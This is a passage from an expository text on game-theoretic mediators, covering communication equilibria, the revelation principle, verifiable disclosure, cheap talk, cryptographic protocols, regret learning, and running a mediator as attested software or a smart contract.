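where both sums run over t, a and b. It must hold for every true type s, every report s′ and every rule r that turns a recommendation a into an action r(a).

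The condition rules out gains from lying, from disobeying and from doing both. Suppose a player gets 2 from reporting honestly and obeying, 0 from lying and then obeying, and 1 from reporting honestly and then disobeying. Neither deviation alone helps the player, but the plan still fails the condition if lying and then disobeying gives the player 3.

*Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* credits the concept to Myerson (1982) and Forges (1986). Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) extends it to games with several stages, in which players can report and receive advice more than once.

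According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any scheme for communicating before the game has the same outcomes as some communication equilibrium. To prove this, take an equilibrium in which players lie to a mediator or ignore its advice. A new mediator can collect honest reports, work out what each player would have reported and done under the old scheme, and recommend those actions. If a player could gain by deceiving the new mediator, that player could have made the same gain by changing strategy in the old scheme, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

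The halfway-price plan, for example, has an equilibrium in which each weak trader claims to be strong with probability 0.6. An honest plan can reproduce the outcome if the mediator randomizes on the traders' behalf. Two weak traders then trade with probability 0.64, and a weak and a strong trader with probability 0.4. This plan misses worthwhile trades in 39% of encounters. The revelation principle lets Myerson conclude that no equilibrium of any mediation plan, honest or not, misses them in fewer than 1/12 of encounters.

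The mediator in a correlated equilibrium receives no messages from the players, which can matter a great deal when they have private information. For example, if one player knows which medicine will work and another has to choose the medicine, but both must act at the same time, the mediator can't help the second player choose.

Milchtaich (2013), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, points out that advice can reflect players' types even if they report nothing, provided outside events affect both the advice and the types. Recent weather, for example, can indicate how much fish a trawler's competitors have to sell.

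### Commitments made after players learn their types

The conditional commitments from the previous section can replace obedience, because a device or program carries out its own part of the plan, but they don't replace honesty. Forges established this in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) for players who choose their commitments at the interim stage, when each knows only their own type. The payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational.

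A plan gives a probability distribution over action combinations for every combination of types. A payoff combination, which now lists an expected payoff for each type of each player, is feasible if some plan produces it. It is incentive compatible if no type would expect a higher payoff under that plan by pretending to be another type.

Interim individual rationality replaces the security-level condition. For each player, the others must have a punishment that limits every type of that player to at most the payoff that type would get under the plan. The punishment can depend on the punishers' own types, but not on the punished player's type, which they don't know.

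Suppose a player likes one of two places, and gets 1 if an opponent chooses that place and 0 otherwise. An opponent who knew the player's type, meaning which place the player likes, could hold the player to 0 by choosing the other place. If the opponent doesn't know the type and chooses the first place with probability p, the type that likes the first place expects p and the other type expects 1 − p. The payoffs a plan promises the two types must therefore add up to at least 1. Forges and Salomon (2014) observe in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* that this condition can't in general be reduced to a separate minimum for each type.

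Commitment doesn't remove the loss of efficiency needed to keep players honest, because the devices can read each other but not the players' types. A weak seller can submit the same device as a strong seller, so comparing devices won't expose the lie. Even with conditional commitments, the traders in Myerson's example would miss a worthwhile trade in at least 1/12 of all encounters.

An acting mediator that collects reports can reach the same payoffs as these commitments. Players have no reason to delegate after a false report because the payoffs are incentive compatible, and no reason to stay out because the payoffs are interim individually rational. Vida and Forges prove that, with two players, every communication equilibrium is interim individually rational, so commitments can achieve everything a recommending mediator can.

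### Disclosure that others can check

Players can avoid the honesty condition if they can prove their types. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add this ability to Forges's model. A player can keep their type secret but can't misreport it. Each player's device also determines which players see the type, depending on the other players' devices.

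In equilibrium, each device discloses its player's type to every player who has submitted the expected device. If all players have done so, the devices carry out the plan for the disclosed types. If one player deviates, the other players' devices still disclose types to one another so that they can coordinate the punishment. They withhold those types from the deviator, who might otherwise use them to find a better response.

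DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational, so incentive compatibility is no longer necessary. In Myerson's example, the traders could show each other their values and make every worthwhile trade at the halfway price.

Letting players disclose their types unconditionally is often enough, because of a process called unravelling. If strong players gain by proving their strength, the others will take silence as a sign of weakness, and every type ends up known. Unconditional disclosure is not always enough, because it can also reveal something that an opponent can exploit.

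DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong and which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could make a sneak attack on either place, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it won't attack without knowing which is the weak point. If inspectors from country 1 assess the army, they will also discover the weak point.

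Suppose, for example, that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, that both types are equally likely, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 expects 0.5 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.5, both types accept and country 1 keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and leaves country 1 with 0.8, while a strong one fights and leaves it with 0.3. Country 1 averages 0.55 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and goes to war half the time.

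A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in. Country 1 would then offer 0.5, which is what country 2 expects from war, but it would also attack the weak point. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection and fights. Unverified claims don't help either, because a weak country 2 would also claim to be strong.

Conditional disclosure prevents the war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer it 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.1 more than it would from fighting, and a weak one gets 0.1 more than it would from the low offer. Country 1 still averages 0.55.

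Unconditional disclosure can also fail when there is no weak point to exploit. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), discusses an auction in which two firms both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm with value s bids s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. If the firms could disclose their values conditionally, they could agree that the one with the higher value wins with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. Each would then expect almost s², nearly twice as much. Unverified reports couldn't support this agreement, because a firm with a low value would exaggerate it.

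### Making the disclosing programs stop

Like Tennenholtz's copy-only programs, the devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that run one another, based on Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with a small probability ε without first running the other program. Private information makes it harder to ensure that the simulations end. A program can't carry out its part of the plan without knowing the other players' types, so it must first find out whether their programs will disclose them. With more than two players, the number of simulations also grows very quickly.

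Their solution uses shared randomness. Each level of simulation has its own random number between 0 and 1, and every program can read the numbers for its own level and the next. A program isn't told which level it is on, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. If the number for a level is below ε, all the expected programs on that level disclose their types without further checks. When this happens on two consecutive levels, as it eventually must, the programs on the first of them can disclose their types and choose their actions, so the chain of simulations stops.

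A deviator might submit a program that keeps starting new simulations. To prevent this, when the number for the next level is below ε, the expected programs run only a version of the others' disclosure programs that stops instead of running another program.

These safeguards make the programs slightly exploitable. A deviator can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 23% of that payoff when ε is 0.1 and 2% when ε is 0.01. But a smaller ε makes the simulations deeper. They average roughly 100 levels when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

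The players also need a way to show their programs without exposing the private information stored in them, which might require secure hardware. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were as transparent and as able to commit as their model assumes.

### Using a report without passing it on

A mediator can act on what a player tells it without revealing it to the other players. Forges and Salomon show why this can matter with an example from 1992 work by Koren. Two people each go to the park or the beach. The row player prefers the park and the column player prefers the beach. A normal player gets 3 for meeting at their favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 if they don't meet. A greedy player gets 3 at their favourite place and 1 at the other, whether or not they meet. The mediator asks each player whether they are normal or greedy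 and follows this plan.

| | Column player normal | Column player greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player normal** | A fair coin sends both to the park or both to the beach | Both go to the beach |
| **Row player greedy** | Both go to the park | Each goes to their favourite place |

Let p be the probability that the column player is normal. A normal row player who reports honestly gets 2 on average against a normal column player and 1 against a greedy one, for an expected payoff of 1 + p. A normal row player who claims to be greedy is always sent to the park and gets 3 if the column player is normal and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3p. Honesty is therefore best when p is at most 1/2, and the same is true for the column player.

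If a recommending mediator passed the reports on, the plan would fail for every positive p. A normal row player could claim to be greedy, go to the park if the column player was normal, and switch to the beach otherwise. The expected payoff would be 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is more than the player gets by reporting honestly.

An acting mediator would do a little better if it announced the reports and then let players withdraw. A normal player who withdrew could still guarantee a payoff of 3/4, so lying would give an expected payoff of 3p + 3(1 − p)/4, and honesty would be best only if p was at most 1/5. Forges and Salomon derive this limit for an infinitely repeated version of the game, in which players reveal their types at the start and can deviate later.

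Confidentiality also matters in the sale. Myerson notes that a weak seller who learned that the buyer was weak would claim to be strong, because a 5/6 chance of $80 is worth more than $50. The mediator could restore honesty with a plan in which a weak buyer always pays $80 and a strong buyer gets a weak seller's item half the time, for $20. But this plan misses worthwhile trades in 1/8 of encounters instead of 1/12, and no plan with honest reports does better if the seller sees the buyer's report first.

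A mediator's recommendations can reveal so much about the other player's type that a player may do better to disobey. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a player's best action depends on the other player's type, which is equally likely to be either of two. One recommendation raises the probability of one type to 2/3, and the player still does best to obey. If the mediator also says what it would have recommended had the player's own type been different, and both recommendations are the same, the probability rises to about 0.8 and the player may do better to disobey.

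Confidentiality therefore changes which payoffs players can reach when they could use the information to lie more profitably, disobey or withdraw. When types are verifiable, it may not affect the payoffs. In the park and beach game, players who know each other's true types can follow the plan for any p without a mediator if they can both see a coin toss, because neither then gains by going elsewhere.

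In the territorial dispute, a neutral inspector could likewise examine country 2's army and tell country 1 only how strong that army is. This would prevent the war, as conditional disclosure does, but country 1 would never learn where the weak point was. With direct disclosure, country 2 is safe only as long as country 1's commitment not to attack lasts.

Voluntary disclosure can match an intermediary even without conditional commitments. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies an informed sender who is no better off disclosing everything than keeping the receiver uninformed. One example is a worker whose employer would use the information to pay them as little as possible. Under further technical conditions, the sender can get virtually the same payoffs by choosing what evidence to show as they could through an intermediary who knows their type. But in some disclosure equilibria, the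 sender is worse off than if they had no evidence to show.

Players who cannot prove their types can also do without a mediator that hears those types. Forges (1990) shows in *Universal Mechanisms* that with at least four players, every payoff that a communication scheme can achieve is also a correlated equilibrium payoff of a game in which the players first talk among themselves. Vida and Forges prove essentially the same for two players, if the conversation can go on as long as necessary. A mediator still gives the players private signals before they talk, but never learns their types.

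## Replacing the mediator with communication, cryptography or learning

In the conversations just described, someone still has to send the players private signals before they talk. When players have no private information, sending such signals is all that a recommending mediator does. The players can sometimes generate these signals themselves through cheap talk, which means exchanging non-binding messages in a game where payoffs depend only on the actions chosen afterwards.

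### Why two players can't do it by talking openly

Two players gain little by talking only to each other. Each can toss private coins and let the results influence what they say, but both know every message. When the conversation ends, neither player's remaining secrets give any information about the other's, so the two choose their actions independently. Those choices must form a Nash equilibrium, or one of them would switch. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) states that only lotteries over Nash equilibria are possible. In Aumann's game, the players can reach an expected payoff of 3 each by talking, as they could with a public coin toss, but not the 10/3 each that a mediator's private advice gives them.

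### Splitting the secret among more people

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more people can draw a combination of actions without a mediator so that each learns only their own part. His procedure works for any distribution whose probabilities are rational numbers. The game itself may have only two players, if two other people help them hide information from each other.

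In a procedure adapted from an example by Gerardi, the players of Aumann's game ask two bystanders, Carol and Dan, for help. Carol secretly lists the mediator's three cells in a random order, numbered 1 to 3, and Dan secretly picks a number from 1 to 3. The players will play the cell that has Dan's number on Carol's list. Carol doesn't know the number and Dan doesn't know the list, so neither knows the cell.

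To tell the row player what to play, Carol assigns the letters P, Q and R to the cells at random. She tells Dan which letter goes with each number, and Dan sends the row player the letter for his number. Carol then sends the row player a key that gives an action for each letter, say a2 for P, a1 for Q and a2 for R. If Dan sends R, the row player plays a2 but can't tell whether R stands for (a2, b1) or (a2, b2), just as if a mediator had recommended a2. Carol and Dan then do the same for the column player with new letters.

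This works only if Carol and Dan are honest and don't share what they know with each other. For example, Carol could favour the column player by sending the row player a key with a2 for every letter. In a game with four players, the people in these roles have their own payoffs.

In Bárány's procedure, two players send each message to a third. If the two versions differ, the receiver announces it, everyone checks a record of past messages, and the other players punish the liar by keeping the liar's payoff as low as they can. Gerardi reports Ben-Porath's finding that the punishers might do better by not punishing, and that a receiver who notices a lie might do better by keeping quiet.

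Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation without Mediation*, looked for procedures that survive these objections. He required a sequential equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow the plan at every point, even after someone has deviated. A natural way to do this is to punish liars by playing a Nash equilibrium, since no player gains by deviating from it alone. Ben-Porath showed that players can come as close as they like to a rational correlated equilibrium if each player gets more from it than from their worst Nash equilibrium and has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs.

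Ben-Porath later published a protocol for three players that always finished within a fixed number of rounds. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, proved that no such protocol can work for every three-player game, because at some point the threat of punishment must stop deterring players. If a suitable punishment exists, three players can succeed with a protocol that has no fixed limit on rounds but takes a constant number on average.

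Gerardi's scheme avoids punishment. Three players send each message to a fourth, who follows the majority, so a single lie has no effect. The scheme needs a fifth player because with only four, every player would be a sender or the receiver, and no message would be private. With five or more players, it produces every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities as a sequential equilibrium.

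*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) reduces the number of players needed to four, the minimum that works for every game. Its proof relies on a player who receives inconsistent messages assuming that the liars lied only to them and that everyone else is still being truthful with one another. Since the others will then play their parts regardless, that player does best to keep playing theirs.

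The restriction to rational probabilities matters little. If all the payoffs in a game are rational numbers, every correlated equilibrium is a lottery over correlated equilibria with rational probabilities, and Gerardi's players can choose among these themselves with a jointly controlled lottery. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proposes using encryption to produce irrational probabilities in a finite number of rounds.

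### A device that makes only public announcements

Two players can also keep a third party but give it much less to do. Lehrer (1996) introduced a machine that receives private messages and responds with public announcements according to a fixed, deterministic rule. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, showed that a single announcement is enough. For the three-cell distribution in Aumann's game, they give a table like this one.

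| | Column player picks 1 | Column player picks 2 | Column player picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player picks 1** | X | X | Z |
| **Row player picks 2** | X | Y | Y |
| **Row player picks 3** | Z | Y | Z |

Each player secretly enters a number chosen at random, and the device announces the letter in the corresponding cell of the table. The row player plays a1 if that letter appears once in their row and a2 if it appears twice. The column player plays b2 if it appears once in their column and b1 if it appears twice.

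Suppose the row player picks 1, the column player picks 2, and the device announces X. The first row has two Xs, so the row player plays a2. The second column has only one X, so the column player plays b2. The row player can tell only that the column player either picked 1 and will play b1, or picked 2 and will play b2. Every row and every column of the table leads to each of the three outcomes exactly once, so neither player can bias the draw by their choice of number.

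Lehrer and Sorin compare their device to an election, in which people vote privately and the result is public. Each player privately sends the device a number, and the device looks up the numbers in a table and announces the result. If the players reveal their numbers after the game, they can check the announcement against the table, but they still have to trust the device to keep the numbers secret until they have acted. Lehrer and Sorin prove that such devices can produce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, and also communication equilibria, in which the players report private information. The devices protect only against players who deviate alone.

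### Encryption between two players

The argument that two players can't correlate their actions by talking holds only if anyone who has a message can work out everything it contains. Encryption makes this false for players with limited computing power. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) used encryption in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* to let two players reproduce the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium, with Aumann's game as their example.

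The row player first puts the three pairs of actions in a random order, say (a2, b2), (a1, b1), (a2, b1). They then encrypt each of the six actions separately and send them to the column player, who can't read them.

The column player picks a position at random, say the third, and sends back a new encryption of the row player's half of that pair. The encryption scheme lets anyone make a new encryption from the old one without being able to read the message. The row player decrypts what it receives and finds a2, but can't tell whether a2 came from the first or the third position.

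Finally, the row player reveals the column player's actions in order, b2, b1, b1, together with the random numbers used to encrypt them. The column player finds b1 in the third position and repeats the encryption to check that it matches. The second position also contains b1, but paired with a different action for the row player, so the column player can't tell whether the row player has a1 or a2.

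Both players could cheat in this version. The row player could replace (a2, b1) with a second copy of (a1, b1), raising the row player's expected payoff from 3.33 to 3.67. The column player could ignore the list, send back a new encryption of a2 and play b2 for a guaranteed payoff of 5. Dodis and colleagues prevent this with cryptographic proofs that show a player has followed the rules without revealing the player's secrets. The whole protocol takes only five messages.

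A player with unlimited computing power could still decrypt everything. The result is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating.

### When a player walks away

The row player learns their action before the column player learns theirs, and could then quit the protocol. Cryptographers often treat this as a failure of the protocol, but in a game both players still have to act. Each player's strategy must therefore include a response to the other's quitting, as Dodis and Rabin point out in *Cryptography and Game Theory*.

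Dodis and colleagues have the remaining player punish a deserter by holding them to the lowest payoff possible. In Aumann's game, the column player punishes the row player by playing b2, which leaves the row player with at most 1. The row player expects 5 from continuing after learning that their action is a1, and 2.5 after learning that it is a2, so they have no reason to stop in either case. In every game, a player who follows a recommendation in a correlated equilibrium expects at least as much as they would get under this punishment, because otherwise they could do better by disobeying.

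The threat is credible in Aumann's game because (a2, b2) is the column player's favourite equilibrium. In other games the threat can be empty, meaning that the player would not want to carry it out. Suppose each player also had an action that left both with nothing. Threatening to use it would be the harshest deterrent, but a player who caught the other cheating would gain nothing by carrying it out. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that they can extend their result to a stricter kind of equilibrium without empty threats.

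The usual way to rule out empty threats is to require players to act optimally after every possible sequence of messages. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, consider this too strict for cryptography. For any particular encrypted message, some short program already contains the decrypted text, so no realistic strategy is optimal every time. They require only that no player could gain by ignoring the other's threat, given that both then respond rationally.

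Two players can use a cryptographic commitment to choose a Nash equilibrium at random. One player commits to a string of random bits, which keeps the string hidden but prevents the player from changing it, and the other replies with a random string. The first player then reveals the committed string, and the two strings together determine which Nash equilibrium they play. Because of the commitment, the players don't have to announce their strings simultaneously. A player who walks away gets the Nash equilibrium that is worst for them.

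Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this works for lotteries over Nash equilibria, provided that no other such lottery gives both players more. In Aumann's game, the theorem covers the coin toss that gives each player 3, but not the mediator's plan that gives each player 10/3, because that plan is not a lottery over Nash equilibria. The same punishment leaves players with 1, so it would also deter them from abandoning the mediator's plan, but the theorem doesn't establish that the full protocol for that plan is free of empty threats. Gradwohl and colleagues leave larger classes of correlated equilibria to future work.

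### How many players must be reliable

In larger groups, some players may collude or have aims that nobody else knows. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern addressed both problems by defining (k, t)-robust equilibria, in which no group of up to k players can gain by deviating and no group of up to t players can make anyone else worse off. The t players may be malicious, or may have payoffs that the others misunderstand.

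The protocols rely on secret sharing, which generalizes the trick with Carol and Dan. To split the secret number 3 among four people, someone picks a random slope, say 5, and gives person x the remainder of 3 + 5x after division by 11, so the four shares are 8, 2, 7 and 1. One share alone reveals nothing, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that share. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret.

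To replace the mediator, every player picks a random number and splits it into shares, one for each player. Each player adds up the shares they receive, which gives them a share of the total, a number that nobody knows or controls. Dodis and Rabin explain how players can keep calculating with shares until they hold shares of each recommended action. Everyone then sends each player the shares of that player's action.

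Secret sharing also shows why the number of players matters. If one of the four people reports a false share, the other three shares are on one line, while any wrong line passes through at most two of the four. With only three people, every pair of shares is on some line, so nobody can tell which share is false. To keep a secret from k people, the dealer uses a curve that takes k + 1 shares to determine. A wrong curve can pass through k honest shares and k false ones, so the n − k honest shares identify the right curve only if n − k > 2k, or n > 3k.

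On networks such as the internet, messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, so a player can't tell a silent player from one whose message is late. The group must therefore be able to continue after receiving only n − k shares, of which k may be false. That leaves n − 2k honest shares. There must still be more than 2k of these, so n must be greater than 4k.

The table shows how many players are enough to replace the mediator under different conditions. The results for messages that arrive on time come from Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), and those for delayed messages come from *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018). The second-to-last column gives the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested deviator, and the last gives the smallest that can tolerate one deviator of each kind.

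| Conditions | Number of players | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, on time | More than 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Also a punishment and known payoffs | More than 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| Messages on time, with public broadcasts, small error | More than 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Messages on time, with cryptography, small error | More than k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Also a public-key infrastructure, small error | More than k + t | 2 | 3 |
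| Private messages, possibly delayed | More than 4k + 4t | 5 | 9 |
| Delayed messages, small error | More than 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Delayed messages, with a punishment, known payoffs and wills | More than 3k + 4t | 4 | 8 |
| The same, small error | More than 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |

A punishment here is a plan that leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium, even if k + t of them don't follow it. With a small error, players can gain slightly by deviating, or the outcome differs slightly from the mediator's. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted system for establishing which encryption key belongs to whom.

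A player waiting for a message can't safely give up, because the message may only be late, so the conversation may never end. In one version of the model, each player therefore leaves a will, which is a set of instructions for what to play in that case. These instructions can include the punishment.

The 2007 paper proves that the first four thresholds in the table are exact when messages arrive on time. With fewer players, there is some game in which the players can't reproduce what a mediator achieves. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves the same for the 4k + 4t threshold when messages are delayed. The 2023 paper on sequential equilibrium shows that ruling out empty threats doesn't increase the number of players needed. For groups of up to k colluding players, that number is still more than 3k with timely messages and more than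 4k with delayed ones.

All of these protocols still require trust. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that their results move that trust from the mediator to private communication channels and, in some cases, to the public-key infrastructure. They argue that people who meet briefly online may find these easier to trust than an intermediary, and may not have time to hire one.

### Learning from repeated play

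Players who face the same game many times can approach correlated equilibrium without any messages. Foster and Vohra showed this in 1997 for players who make well-calibrated forecasts of one another and choose the best reply to those forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, over the many occasions when a player gives b1 a 30% probability, the opponent plays it about 30% of the time. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell found a simpler rule based on regret.

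A player's regret for a and a′ is how much more they would have earned per round if they had played a′ every time they actually played a. Let μ(a, b) be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose the cell (a, b). The row player's regret is then

Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)], summed over b.

A player's regret for a pair of actions is the expression in the obedience inequality with its sign reversed. The frequencies of play are a correlated equilibrium if no player has positive regret for any pair of actions, and close to a correlated equilibrium if all the regrets are small.

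In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player usually repeats their last action and switches to another with a probability proportional to their regret for not having played it. Suppose in ten rounds of Aumann's game, the row player played a2 four times against b1 and twice against b2. Playing a1 instead would have gained 1 in each of the four rounds and lost 1 in each of the two, so the regret is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2. After playing a2, the row player has some chance of switching to a1. If every player follows this rule, all positive regrets shrink towards zero. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs.

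A less demanding kind of learner measures regret only against playing one fixed action in every round. The play of such learners approaches the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, because both this regret and the condition for those equilibria add up the comparisons for all the player's actions.

Learning doesn't let anyone choose the equilibrium. The frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, but they may keep moving within that set or settle anywhere in it. In Aumann's game, they might approach the distribution worth 10/3 to each player or the one worth only 2. A mediator can announce the better one and use it from the first round.

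Learning doesn't produce a correlated draw in any particular round. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, the players see the same history and then randomize separately, so the correlation appears only in the record of many rounds, which two players who meet once don't have. Even after a thousand rounds, the players' next actions aren't drawn jointly from the long-run frequencies, with each player told only their own action.

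*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) considers two-player games with more complicated sets of strategies, in which a player can blend several basic strategies into one. It shows that a mediator in such games can achieve everything possible with private advice by recommending only basic strategies, so ordinary correlated equilibrium still describes what advice can do.

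### What talk can't replace

A mediator who recommends actions could achieve any outcome that players can achieve through cheap talk. By the revelation principle, any such outcome is also the outcome of a correlated equilibrium, or of a communication equilibrium if the players have private information.

Talking achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players could use cryptography to calculate together that both should cooperate, and to prove to each other that they calculated correctly, but each would still earn 1 more by defecting. Dodis and colleagues stress that cryptography can't enforce honest behaviour here, because even a player caught cheating remains free to choose their most profitable action. Regret-minimizing learners also end up defecting, since defecting would have earned them more in every round in which they cooperated.

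An acting mediator gets both players to cooperate because a player who delegates no longer has a move to make. Players who want the same result without a mediator need something else to carry out their decisions, such as an enforceable contract or programs that read each other's code.

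## When the mediator is itself a program

A program can act as the mediator, and the one for the prisoner's dilemma would take only a few lines of code. But the theorems assume that everyone knows the mediator's rule and that nobody can change it. They also assume that players who delegate can't take back their move, that the mediator knows who has delegated, that its random draws stay hidden, and that it has no stake in the result. Software runs on a computer that somebody owns, so none of these assumptions holds automatically.

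### Showing which program is running

Publishing the code makes the rule public, but doesn't show that the computer's owner is running that code. Secure hardware can show this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer that isolates a program and its data from all other software on the machine, including the owner's. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how the hardware proves which program it is running. A player sends the hardware a random number. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash and the number with a secret key. The player checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old signature.

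With this procedure, called remote attestation, players have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the computer's owner.

If the mediator uses a language model, its rule includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Duddu and He's prototype takes about a minute to hash a model with 7 to 9 billion weights, and it does this only once. Signing a record of each answer adds less than 0.2% to the running time. However, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues point out in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that full attestation in practice requires open models and open code. They suggest that a public model could inspect any secret code and report whether it violates the players' conditions, but they have not built this and describe the result as a soft guarantee.

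Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a manufacturer. The operator publishes a commitment to a model's weights and later proves that those weights produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights. In March 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) still described such proofs as requiring too much computation to be practical, and *NanoZK* (2026) reported measurements only for components smaller than those of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

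Proving costs have since fallen a great deal. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) proves every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This costs about 6 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. These proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and handles a 400-billion-parameter model, but only for passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

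Sampling matters for a mediator that has to randomize, and Solberg's proofs cover sampling with a random seed that the operator did not choose. A player who knew the seed and had the model could calculate the draw in advance, so the players must not learn the seed until they have acted. They also have to accept a slightly different model as their mediator, because the proofs apply to a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. That version's top-ranked next token matches the original's 86% of the time.

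### Giving up the move

An attested program can compute "cooperate" for a player who then defects, so a mediator that plays for its clients must control whatever the action requires. This is easy in a simulation. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), AI agents propose rules for a mediator, vote on them, and choose for each trade whether to delegate to it. The simulation holds the goods, so if both sides delegate, neither can withhold a delivery.

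Outside a simulation, a smart contract can do the same with money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Nobody can change the contract after deployment, and it can hold deposits and pay them out automatically.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) analyses what players could achieve with such contracts. Each player submits a reaction function, which specifies their action for every combination of the others' actions. A coordinating contract finds a combination of actions consistent with all the reaction functions and carries it out. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit "do what the other does", mutual cooperation is consistent. A player who switched to "always defect" would leave mutual defection as the only consistent outcome, and get 1 instead of 2.

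Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every game of this kind has an equilibrium, and that players can secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without risking a payoff below their security level. They only sketch the contract. When both players match each other's actions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the theory assumes that players judge their reaction functions by the consistent outcome they like best. A real contract would need a rule for choosing that outcome, as a mediator does.

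The contract can transfer money it holds, but it can't deliver goods or withdraw an army, so the most it can do to a player who breaks a promise is take that player's deposit. With the payoffs in the first table, a deposit of 1 removes the gain from defecting against a cooperator, provided the contract can detect what the player did.

A contract can check which accounts have paid in, but one firm could control several accounts and delegate from only some of them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, describes a system, Omega, in which each agent's messages carry an attested fingerprint of its entire software configuration. Another system, BlockA2A, records agents' actions on a ledger and lets smart contracts revoke their permissions. These tools identify software, but the mediator also needs a way to link each copy to the player it acts for, especially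 if several players use the same product.

### Hidden draws and hidden interests

Everyone can read the data on a public blockchain, so an ordinary smart contract can't hide a random draw. Secure hardware can keep the draw secret as long as it doesn't leak data.

Even occasional leaks can make a threat fail. In the game where player 3 chooses between A and B, player 3 expects a payoff of 1/2 from leaving if the mediator's draw stays hidden, but gets 1 after learning it. If the draw leaks with probability λ, the expected payoff from leaving is (1 − λ)/2 + λ, or (1 + λ)/2. A plan that gives player 3 a payoff of 0.6 for staying therefore works only if λ is at most 0.2.

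*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists demonstrated leaks of this kind, in which attackers infer secrets from a processor's timing or its pattern of memory access. Duddu and He close one such channel by having the model always generate the same number of tokens, because generation time would otherwise reveal the length of the answer. They do not defend against attacks on the hardware itself.

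*A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in Intermediated Trade* (2025) proposes a contract that uses cryptography and secure hardware to collect reports privately from two broker-dealers while still allowing audits. If some equilibrium gives both dealers their minimum profit margins, the contract selects a trade that does so, and neither dealer can gain by misreporting.

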